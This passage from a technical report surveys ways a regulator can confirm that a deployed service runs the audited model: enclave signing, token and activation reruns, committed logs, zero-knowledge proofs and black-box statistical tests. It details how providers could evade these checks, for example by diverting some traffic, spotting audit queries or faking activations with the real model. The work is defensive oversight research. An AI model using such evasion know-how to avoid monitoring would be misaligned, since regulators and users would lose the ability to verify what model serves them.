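The regulator needs the provider's help to link a reply to M's weights, because matching files on the provider's disk do not show which model is answering users in C. The evidence must come from the moment the reply is served. The provider can run the service in an enclave that signs every reply, keep records so that some requests can be rerun on a trusted copy of M, or supply a mathematical proof that M's weights produced the reply.

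### Serving from an enclave

*Attestable Audits* describes a protocol with three stages:

1. Prepare (optional). The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a quantised copy, hashes both versions and signs a statement that one came from the other. It returns the copy in encrypted form and shuts down.
2. Audit. The developer and the auditor send their material to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the result to the model and the test.
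3. Inference. Another enclave downloads the signed statements, loads the provider's model and hashes it. If the hash does not match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, a user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes back with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The enclave encrypts this record for the user, so the conversation stays private. If M gives a dangerous answer, the user can show the record to the regulator, and the provider cannot easily claim that somebody invented the answer or that it came from another model.

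The signatures help only if somebody checks them. A provider could send half its traffic to an ordinary server, and those replies would arrive without valid signatures, but few users would notice. The app that people use in C should therefore automatically reject any reply without a valid signature. The enclave also has to contain the system prompt, the filters and everything else in M's manifest. Anyone who had extracted a chip's signing key could still sign replies from any model.

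The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. On 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, it generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, 600 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 18 hours in the enclave and 10 minutes on the GPU.

The *Attestable Audits* prototype cost about 48 times as much per token in its enclave as on a GPU. According to the paper's table of results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's text gives the ratio as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the increase came from doing without a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the price. The researchers expected GPU enclaves to bring the overhead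 down to perhaps five times. This now looks pessimistic, since Trask and colleagues put it below 5% for their H100 enclave.

A more serious problem is that the protocol lets a provider serve the full model after an auditor has tested only the quantised copy, although the two can score differently. For example, the quantised copy's summaries scored 0.47 for similarity to reference summaries, while the full model's scored 0.58. Users of the full model would get signed records showing the quantised copy's score. The regulator should accept such a record only if the institute tested exactly the version the provider serves.

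### How commercial services compare

Several companies already run models in enclaves, mainly to keep users' prompts private. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model inside a TDX virtual machine. The service's public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, which is close to what the regulator needs.

Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine credentials only after checking its attestation against "internal reference values", according to the IT firm noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An outsider who doesn't know those values can't use them to confirm which model is running. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a scheme that releases decryption keys only to machines that started up with the expected software, but they called it an early sketch.

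As described, none of these systems links a reply to an audit result. With a service like Azure's, the institute could create that link by signing a statement that the approved version is the one it tested. With Google's, it would need the reference values before it could sign such a statement.

### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

If the provider does not use enclaves, someone can repeat a user's request on a trusted copy of M and compare the results. But an honest provider's numbers will often differ slightly from the trusted copy's, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added.

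On a busy server this order keeps changing, because the server processes several users' requests together as a batch and the software may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy a server was, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed. The result of a calculation can also depend on the type of GPU. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example that comes to 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

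These small differences occasionally change a token, after which the two replies diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different replies to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even at temperature 0. So if the trusted copy's reply differs from the provider's, that alone is not evidence of cheating.

### Comparing tokens

Karvonen and colleagues prevent this drift by giving the trusted copy the provider's finished reply instead of having it write its own. At each position, they compute which token the copy would have picked next. The copy can process all positions at once, so checking a reply is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

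The two sides also need the same random numbers. In a common method of sampling, the model gives each possible token a score ℓ. The software adds T × g, where T is the temperature and g is random noise, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. The method, Token-DiFR, then measures this gap at each position:

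gap = (highest ℓ + T × g) − (ℓ + T × g for the provider's token)

Suppose that M's temperature is 0.7 and the trusted copy gives "Sorry" a score of 1.90 with noise of 0.50, for a total of 1.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 2.25. It gives "Sure" a score of 2.00 with noise of 0.30, for a total of 2.00 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 2.21. If the provider's reply has "Sorry" here, the gap is zero. If it has "Sure", the gap is 0.04, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 0.45 would leave a much more suspicious gap of 1.80. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

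More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The table shows how well the method detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, when the honest runs were on a mix of A100 and H200 GPUs. It also includes Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal numbers instead of its tokens. The scores are a version of AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

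| Change | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 3,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory (KV cache) quantised to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

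Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change completely in this test. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, Token-DiFR detected even this change within a few thousand tokens. Serving software can affect the results more than quantisation does. An honest run of the same model with different serving software had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left that run out of their main honest group. For M, the authorised configurations should therefore name both the GPUs and the serving software.

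The regulator should choose the seeds, or both sides should agree on a rule that derives each seed from the request. Otherwise, the provider could generate many replies from M and send the one it liked best. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how probable the provider's tokens were on average. But a provider running a quantised model can defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model after this adjustment.

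In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. They used temperature 0, which needs no seed. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but at least two of them used an older message format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service's set-up is different, but not necessarily worse. A dishonest provider could pass the test by serving the real model only when a user asks for temperature 0.

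### Comparing activations

Activation-DiFR can detect some changes from far fewer tokens. For selected tokens, the provider multiplies the model's activations, usually several thousand numbers, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, such as eight numbers. The trusted copy's activations are multiplied by the same matrix. The matrix roughly preserves distances, so if the two short lists are far apart, the original activations probably were too.

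An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the hardest comparison, with the provider on A100s and the verifier on H200s, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. They also report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation, though they are comparing it with their own method.

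Both methods show only that the activations fit the text, not that M wrote it. The provider in C could write the reply with a version of M retrained to refuse less, then run the real M over the finished text and submit those activations. Karvonen and colleagues answer that a cheating provider would still have to pay to run the real model. That answer works for a provider that wants to save money, but not for one that wants fewer refusals and will pay extra for them.

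Token-DiFR has a better chance of catching this, but the evidence may be in only a few tokens. Once a reply has begun "Sure, here is how", the real M might continue it in much the same way, so most of the later gaps would be small. An average over thousands of tokens could hide the large gap at the beginning. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens, and they achieved perfect detection with 10,000 tokens by counting only the very largest gaps. For M, the regulator should use this version alongside the average and check the start of each reply particularly closely.

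### Making the rerun match exactly

Any tolerance for honest differences also makes some cheating possible. Alimoğlu (2026) studied a looser check that compares the meaning of two answers in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*. With a fixed threshold, fabricated answers to the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials, even when the verifier repeated the request five times. More repetition did not help because it only gave a more precise measurement of an answer that was already within the tolerance.

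An exact match would remove this room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the apparent randomness of ordinary serving software is nearly always predictable. To reproduce a calculation to the last bit, the verifier needs to know:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format that the provider serves
- how the provider divides the model among its GPUs
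- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Most of these rarely change, so recording the batch size adds only about one number per step. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in a batch affected the results but their content didn't, so the verifier doesn't need to see other users' conversations. The verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens. A few programs add numbers in a truly unpredictable order. Among the models Cankaya tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem because of how it handled 4-bit weights.

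The verifier does not need the same type of GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. For one attention block (a part of each layer) of a model with four billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. It doesn't yet cover GPUs from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take three server processors for the raw arithmetic and at least ten times as many to imitate the GPU's rounding.

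The provider can also make its results independent of the batch, but this used to be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the speed of the whole batch fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed reproducible output. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown by keeping most of the fast software and fixing only the few settings that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in reproducible modes.

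In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fixed the GPU type, software and seeds and repeated 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. All 10,000 runs matched exactly, but no runs matched between an A100 and an H100. A provider that uses exact reruns must therefore keep to one type of GPU or record which type served each request.

### Where the trusted copy can sit

All of these comparisons need M's weights, which neither the regulator nor the institute may hold. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods therefore can't verify closed models from outside. But the trusted copy could run in an enclave in the country where the service already runs. That would be A if the developer serves C from its own machines there, or C if a licensed provider already has the weights there. The weights don't have to cross another border, and nobody new gets a readable copy.

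The enclave would hash the weights and compare them with the root in M's manifest. It would then repeat the selected requests and report only how many failed. The regulator would check the enclave's attestation before trusting that count. Alves and colleagues use a similar arrangement to protect users' data. Several servers each hold part of a decryption key and release their parts only to an enclave running the approved software.

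*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate verification server on isolated hardware. The server is designed to catch an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out through its replies, but it could also detect whether the model had been substituted. Running one would also benefit the developer by revealing bugs. Anthropic once took weeks to find a fault in its serving software. If the developer controlled the server, though, the regulator would have to trust the developer's results unless it could inspect the machine or run the check in an enclave.

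### How many requests to check

Repeating every request would be expensive, so the regulator should check a random sample. Suppose the provider sends a fraction p of requests to another model. The chance that a random sample of n requests includes none of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of including at least one, n must be large enough that

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

If p is 5%, the regulator needs 59 requests, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 0.048. If p is 1%, it needs 299, and if p is 0.1%, it needs 2,995. These numbers are almost the same whether the service handles a hundred thousand requests a day or a hundred million.

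The regulator's sample may include a diverted request that the comparison fails to detect. If the comparison detects only 80% of diverted requests, a 5% diversion rate is effectively 4%, and the regulator needs 74 requests instead of 59. False alarms matter even more. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest requests would flag about three in a sample of 299, so an honest provider would nearly always appear to be diverting requests. The regulator should use an exact rerun, or follow up each flagged request with a stricter check.

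Averaging over all the tokens doesn't solve this. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap was between 0.00 and 0.02 for honest runs with the main serving software, depending on the hardware, and 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. If only 5% of requests went to the 4-bit copy, the overall average would rise by at most 0.0025, which ordinary hardware differences could easily hide. The regulator has to judge requests one at a time, and the methods that work on a few tokens are better for that.

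A provider could also divert only certain requests, such as sending dangerous ones to a model that refuses less. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the provider diverts all of those, a random sample of all traffic would need 29,956 requests for a 95% chance of including one. Having an agreed classifier in the enclave pick out the dangerous requests, and sampling only from those, would take far fewer requests. If the provider diverted 5% of them, a sample of 59 would again be enough.

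### Committing to the records before the draw

If the provider knew which 59 requests the regulator would check, it could run them again on the real M and replace the old records. It therefore has to commit to all its records before anyone draws the sample:

1. For every request, the provider saves the prompt, the reply, the seed and the details needed for a rerun. It gives the user a signed receipt containing the record's hash.
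2. At the end of the day, it combines the hashes of all the records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root in a transparency log.
3. The regulator then publishes a fresh random number, and a fixed rule turns it into a list of records.
4. The provider sends the listed records to the enclave with the hashes that link them to the root. For a million records, this takes 20 hashes per record.
5. The enclave repeats the requests. A missing record counts as a failure, because otherwise the provider could simply withhold the bad ones.

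*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order. The provider commits to the model's internal numbers, and then an unpredictable random function selects the positions to recalculate. Alimoğlu also includes the comparison method and threshold in the commitment, so nobody can loosen the test after seeing the results.

The Merkle tree can't show that the provider recorded every request, so a dishonest provider could leave out the diverted ones. To check, the regulator can send its own requests through ordinary user accounts and later look for their receipts in the tree. If the provider left out a random 5% of all requests, a regulator that sent 59 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

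Provider logs are available today, but they are much weaker evidence. As noze points out, an ordinary log shows that a request happened but not which weights produced the response. Logging is also off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Proving the calculation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider would commit to M's weights once, then supply with each reply a proof that those weights, given the prompt and seed, produce that reply. The regulator would check each proof against the commitment, and nobody would need a trusted copy of M or a trusted chip.

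This is practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose the provider says that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. The regulator can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A(Br) = Cr. With

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and C = (19 22; 43 50),

where each semicolon starts a new row, and r = (1, 2), both sides come to (63, 143). If the provider had changed the 22 to 23, the right side would be (65, 143) and the check would fail. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion multiplications, but this check takes about 300 million. A wrong C could pass for an unlucky choice of r, so real systems choose r from a huge range of numbers. They also carry out related checks on commitments, so that the regulator never sees the matrices.

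*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using zkSNARKs to prove a model's test results, which users otherwise have to trust. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) later adapted the DeepSeek model to produce proofs that stay the same size however long the calculation is.

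Speed was the main obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. The estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's speed as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for that model. The 803-second figure matches that speed only if one proof covers about 2,000 tokens, in which case proving the whole reply would take about 13 minutes, not 18 days.

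*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished reply as a whole. It handles about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a Gemma 3 model, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran the system on a model with 0.27 billion weights and measured 57.1 tokens a minute, 11% below the reported speed for that setting.

Newer systems handle much larger models. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 40 to 65 tokens a second. It doesn't yet hide the weights, so M's developer could not use it. FlashProve hides them and, according to *Sable*, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token on a much larger mixture-of-experts model, with texts of 1,024 tokens. In August 2026, the company Attestable (unconnected with the protocol of a similar name) reported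 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, according to noze. Its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens and rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The company has not named its proof method, so outsiders can't assess how secure it is.

If M has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, proving each token at FlashProve's rate would take about 0.56 seconds of GPU time. Proving the replies to 299 sampled requests, at 200 tokens each, would take about nine GPU-hours. Proving every reply for a service with a million such requests a day would keep about 1,300 GPUs busy. These estimates depend on the rate holding for a much larger model, and they leave out the prompts. The proofs in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) are eight megabytes each, so storing a million of them would take more than eight terabytes.

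Proving only part of each calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for a random selection of the model's layers, with models of up to 70 billion weights, but reports only one run for the largest. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines H100 enclaves with occasional zero-knowledge proofs to defend against hardware attacks. In simulations it kept 99% of normal speed and added $0.07 per request, or $70,000 a day for a million daily requests. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) avoids these proofs by adding a few extra tokens to a system that already hides users' prompts from the provider, so it adds little work only if the provider already runs such a system.

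The provider could commit to the weights of a different model and produce valid proofs for all of that model's replies, so the institute's test enclave should compute the commitment from the weights it tests and put it in M's manifest. If the proof system rounds numbers differently from the ordinary service, the version with that rounding must also be an authorised configuration. The proof covers only the steps included in its statement, so a filter that changes M's reply afterwards needs its own proof or signature.

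For M, the regulator should ask for attested serving, which covers every reply with little overhead. It should also have an enclave repeat 299 randomly chosen requests each month. Because a compromised chip could undermine both checks, the provider should also agree to supply a zero-knowledge proof for any disputed reply, once a proof system can handle a model of M's size. *VeriLLM* similarly reserves such proofs for disagreements that a rerun can't settle. At FlashProve's rate, proving a 200-token reply would take about two minutes of GPU time.

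## Checking the deployed model from outside

Attested serving, reruns and mathematical proofs all need the provider's help, and a provider with something to hide may refuse or stall. The regulator in C can still open an ordinary customer account, send prompts, and compare the replies with those the institute collected from M during the audit.

M can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a single unfamiliar reply proves little. The regulator has to compare probabilities. Its null hypothesis, in the form that Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, is that for every prompt x and every possible reply y

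P<sub>service</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>M</sub>(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of getting the reply y to the prompt x. The alternative is that the two sides differ for at least some prompts. Here M means the whole audited system, including its system prompt, temperature and filters, because a customer sees only their combined effect.

Sending the institute's 600 secret prompts to the service would reveal them to the provider, so the regulator needs different prompts. It can learn about the service only from the responses to those prompts.

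### Simple checks that fail

The easiest check is to ask the service which model it is. Cai and colleagues asked the original and 8-bit versions of four models such questions 500 times each. The answers usually identified only the model's family and developer, and answers about size or quantisation were correct less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. Telling three other models that they were Meta's Llama made the check much less accurate, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

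Auditors can train a classifier to distinguish models by the style of their replies. Earlier classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell each of four models from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

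Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. The copy scored higher than the original on a set of hard science questions. A provider that doesn't disclose its sampling temperature can also blame a low score on that setting.

Log probabilities are much more sensitive to changes in the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But an auditor needs a reference copy of the model to interpret them, and the provider has to report the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues compared did not.

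### Comparing two sets of replies

Model equality testing needs only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced it in *Model Equality Testing*. The regulator collects several replies to each prompt from both M and the service, and measures whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

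Here y and y′ are two replies from M, z and z′ are two replies from the service to the same prompt, and E is the average. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two replies are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both have the same token.

Suppose each word is one token and the regulator has three replies from each side:

- M: "I cannot help", "I cannot help", "I cannot assist"
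- Service: "I can help", "I can explain", "I can explain"

The three pairs of M's replies match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The service's pairs match in 2, 2 and 3 positions, which also averages 2.33. The nine pairs with one reply from each side have 11 matches in total, an average of 1.22. The MMD is therefore 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22, or about 2.22.

A permutation test shows whether 2.22 is unusually large. If the service runs M, it shouldn't matter which replies carry which label. There are ten ways to divide the six replies into two groups of three. The real division gives 2.22 and the next highest gives 1.11, so only one division in ten reaches 2.22 and the p-value is 0.1. That is the lowest p-value possible with three replies per side. Four per side allow 35 divisions and a p-value of about 0.03. With more replies, the test uses a random sample of divisions, such as 1,000.

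Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with ten replies to each, so one test takes 250 queries. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against a range of quantised and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training data were computer code unrelated to the Wikipedia prompts. Substitution of an entirely different model was even easier to detect, except between close relatives in the Llama family. The test was poor at distinguishing a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original.

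The Hamming kernel effectively compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If M answers "Yes, safely" half the time and "No, never" the other half, a model that answers "Yes, never" and "No, safely" equally often has an MMD of zero from M. Real models rarely differ in exactly this way, but a high p-value does not prove that two models are the same.

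In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that nine companies offered under the names of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

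The test may flag a service for a trivial difference. When other researchers ran it on Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model, it flagged the service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After they put the space back, the test flagged the service in about 21% of trials.

### Asking each question only once

Those researchers were Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who proposed an alternative in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It needs 100 queries to the service and much more work on the auditor's own machines:

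1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each to the service once.
2. A trusted copy of M writes 100 replies to each prompt.
3. The copy scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, finds the rank of the token in the reply and takes its logarithm. The score is the average. Three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 4 give (0 + 0 + 1.39) ÷ 3, or about 0.46.
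4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates what share of M's 100 replies scored lower than the service's reply, dividing ties at random. If 30 scored lower, the share is 0.30.
5. If the service runs M, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, so the 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With the n shares sorted from lowest to highest as r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>, it is

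1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r<sub>i</sub>)²

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. Four well-spread shares, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, give about 0.02. Four shares bunched at the top, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, give about 0.61. A service with shares like these is choosing tokens that M considers unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of traffic. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was 39%, 64% and 59%, compared with 21%, 63% and 50% for model equality testing. Against 8-bit copies it was only 5%, 13% and 5%, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. Hidden system prompts designed to switch off a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

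The regulator can't run the rank test with stored replies alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that model equality testing needs only samples from both sides, whereas the rank test also needs the model's scores for each possible token. To get those scores, someone has to feed the service's new replies through M.

### Recognising a model by its answers and mistakes

Two other methods try to identify the model behind a service. LLMmap sends eight specially written queries. A trained classifier turns the replies into a fingerprint and finds the closest match in a collection of known models. The queries cost almost nothing, but the result depends on which models are in the collection.

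KBF (short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint") comes with sets of questions near the limit of what a model knows. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question. If M always says a small town was founded in 1847 when the correct year is 1874, and the service shares this mistake and many similar ones with M, the service probably runs M or a closely related model.

*CertClaim*, the November 2026 paper that proposed agreeing on a list of authorised configurations, compared these methods on the same services. The table shows each method's average AUC for distinguishing substitutes from honest services, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

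| What replaced the claimed model | LLMmap | KBF | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Another model from the same developer | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| A retrained or edited version | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| A quantised version | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The methods have different weaknesses, but all three do poorly on retrained or edited versions of M, the versions that matter most to the regulator in C. Someone who retrains M to refuse less has little reason to change its answers about small towns, so the retrained version will probably make the same mistakes about them.

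### Diverting only part of the traffic

A provider could send a fraction q of requests to a cheaper model and the rest to M. Customers then receive a mixture:

P<sub>service</sub> = (1 − q) P<sub>M</sub> + q P<sub>other</sub>

MMD is a squared distance, so if the provider diverts a fraction q of requests, the MMD falls to q² times its full value. Diverting 20% of requests reduces it to 4%. In the example with three replies per side, it would drop from 2.22 to about 0.09, which could easily occur by chance.

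Cai and colleagues found this effect in practice. When 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, the rate at which it flags honest services. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues reported much higher power. Cai and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling the replies, which can reduce power somewhat, but that may not explain the whole gap.

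The provider might also recognise test queries and use M only for those. Auditors therefore try to make their queries look like ordinary traffic. Ten requests to continue the same Wikipedia passage would look odd, so auditors can instead send 100 different questions from real conversations.

Lu and colleagues tested this on coding tasks. They gave a simple classifier ten leaked audits and set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary requests. It flagged more than 99% of the audit tasks that the researchers had written themselves, but only about 1% of those based on new problem reports from the same software projects that customers were asking about. The regulator should likewise base its prompts on what people in C ask, replace them regularly and send them from accounts that don't reveal who owns them.

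### Why honest providers fail

All the tests so far compare the service with one fixed version of M. A provider that switches to another authorised configuration, such as a different system prompt, changes the replies without breaking any rule. The null hypothesis is then false, and a good test will reject it.

Collecting more replies makes an authorised change more likely to lead to a false accusation. Suppose M begins its replies to a certain prompt with "Sure" 50% of the time, and an authorised system prompt raises this to 55%. An auditor testing at the 5% level would accuse the honest provider about 13% of the time after 100 replies, about 88% of the time after 1,000, and almost always with enough replies.

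Lu and colleagues showed this with their nine honest configurations of Qwen3.5-27B. Model equality testing and the rank test rejected every service that turned reasoning mode off. KBF flagged 67.5% of services that used the developer's recommended settings for reasoning.

The researchers' own evidence had the same weakness, which is why its rate of false accusations was 68.6% when the test compared against the default configuration alone but 1.4% when it compared against all nine. For open models, quadrupling the testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0% when the test used a single reference. That average never exceeded 3.9% when the test allowed for every authorised configuration.

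Widening the tolerance around the default doesn't help, because some honest configurations behave less like the default than some altered models do. With a tolerance just wide enough to accept all nine configurations, the check detected only 26.3% of substitutes. It never detected the 4-bit version, a version with its refusals removed, or another lightly edited version.

Gao and colleagues had already dealt with a small version of this problem. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so they tested each service against both and flagged it only if it failed both tests.

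### Making all the evidence fit one configuration

*CertClaim* extends this idea to longer lists of configurations and several kinds of evidence. It is designed for coding agents, where the provider controls most of the settings, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model in every authorised configuration on between 4 and 16 batches of coding tasks. Each batch usually has three tasks in two versions, for example with and without an instruction to run the tests before finishing.
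2. It sends a new batch through the service. It records how the agent works, including how often it reads, edits and tests files, how many calls it makes and how much it writes.
3. It sends separate queries that are more sensitive to the weights. For open models, these include a version of the rank test with 400 or 1,600 prompts at two temperatures. For commercial models, they come from older methods, including model equality testing and KBF.
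4. For each configuration, it combines all the evidence into one p-value.
5. It rejects the provider's claim only if the p-value is 5% or lower for every configuration.

An honest provider uses one of the listed configurations throughout the audit. That configuration's p-value will be 5% or lower in at most 5% of audits, and the auditor clears the provider if any configuration's p-value is above 5%. The risk of a false accusation is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is and however much evidence the auditor collects.

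The order of the last two steps matters. Suppose M has two authorised configurations, A and B, and the provider is secretly serving a 4-bit copy. The tests produce these p-values:

| Evidence | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent works | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Ranks of its tokens | 0.006 | 0.35 |

*CertClaim* checks each configuration against both kinds of evidence, because no honest service can use A for its behaviour and B for its tokens. It takes the lower p-value in each column and doubles it, since two tests give two chances of a false alarm. The results are 0.012 for A and 0.008 for B, so neither configuration explains all the evidence and the claim fails. If each kind of evidence were compared only with the configuration that fits it best, the provider would pass with 0.40 and 0.35.

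In the experiments, this rule caught every audit of a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B that ran in an authorised configuration. When each kind of evidence could match a different configuration, the check caught two thirds of them. For a 6-bit copy of Devstral, a smaller coding model, the rule again caught every audit, and the alternative caught one third.

### Results for eight models

Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models, three open and five commercial. Each pair of numbers below shows the percentage of honest audits that led to a false accusation, then the average percentage of substitutes detected. The rank test needs the weights, so it doesn't work on the commercial models.

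| Claimed model | Model equality testing | Rank test | LLMmap | KBF | *CertClaim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 / 40 | 70 / 98 | 48 / 30 | 19 / 53 | 1 / 100 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 76 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 5 / 60 | 0 / 60 | 7 / 100 |
| Devstral | 14 / 58 | 71 / 68 | 5 / 43 | 0 / 54 | 2 / 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 / 100 | – | 11 / 69 | 0 / 69 | 0 / 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 / 100 | – | 36 / 93 | 100 / 76 | 3 / 100 |
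| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 / 100 | – | 19 / 81 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 / 100 | – | 8 / 69 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
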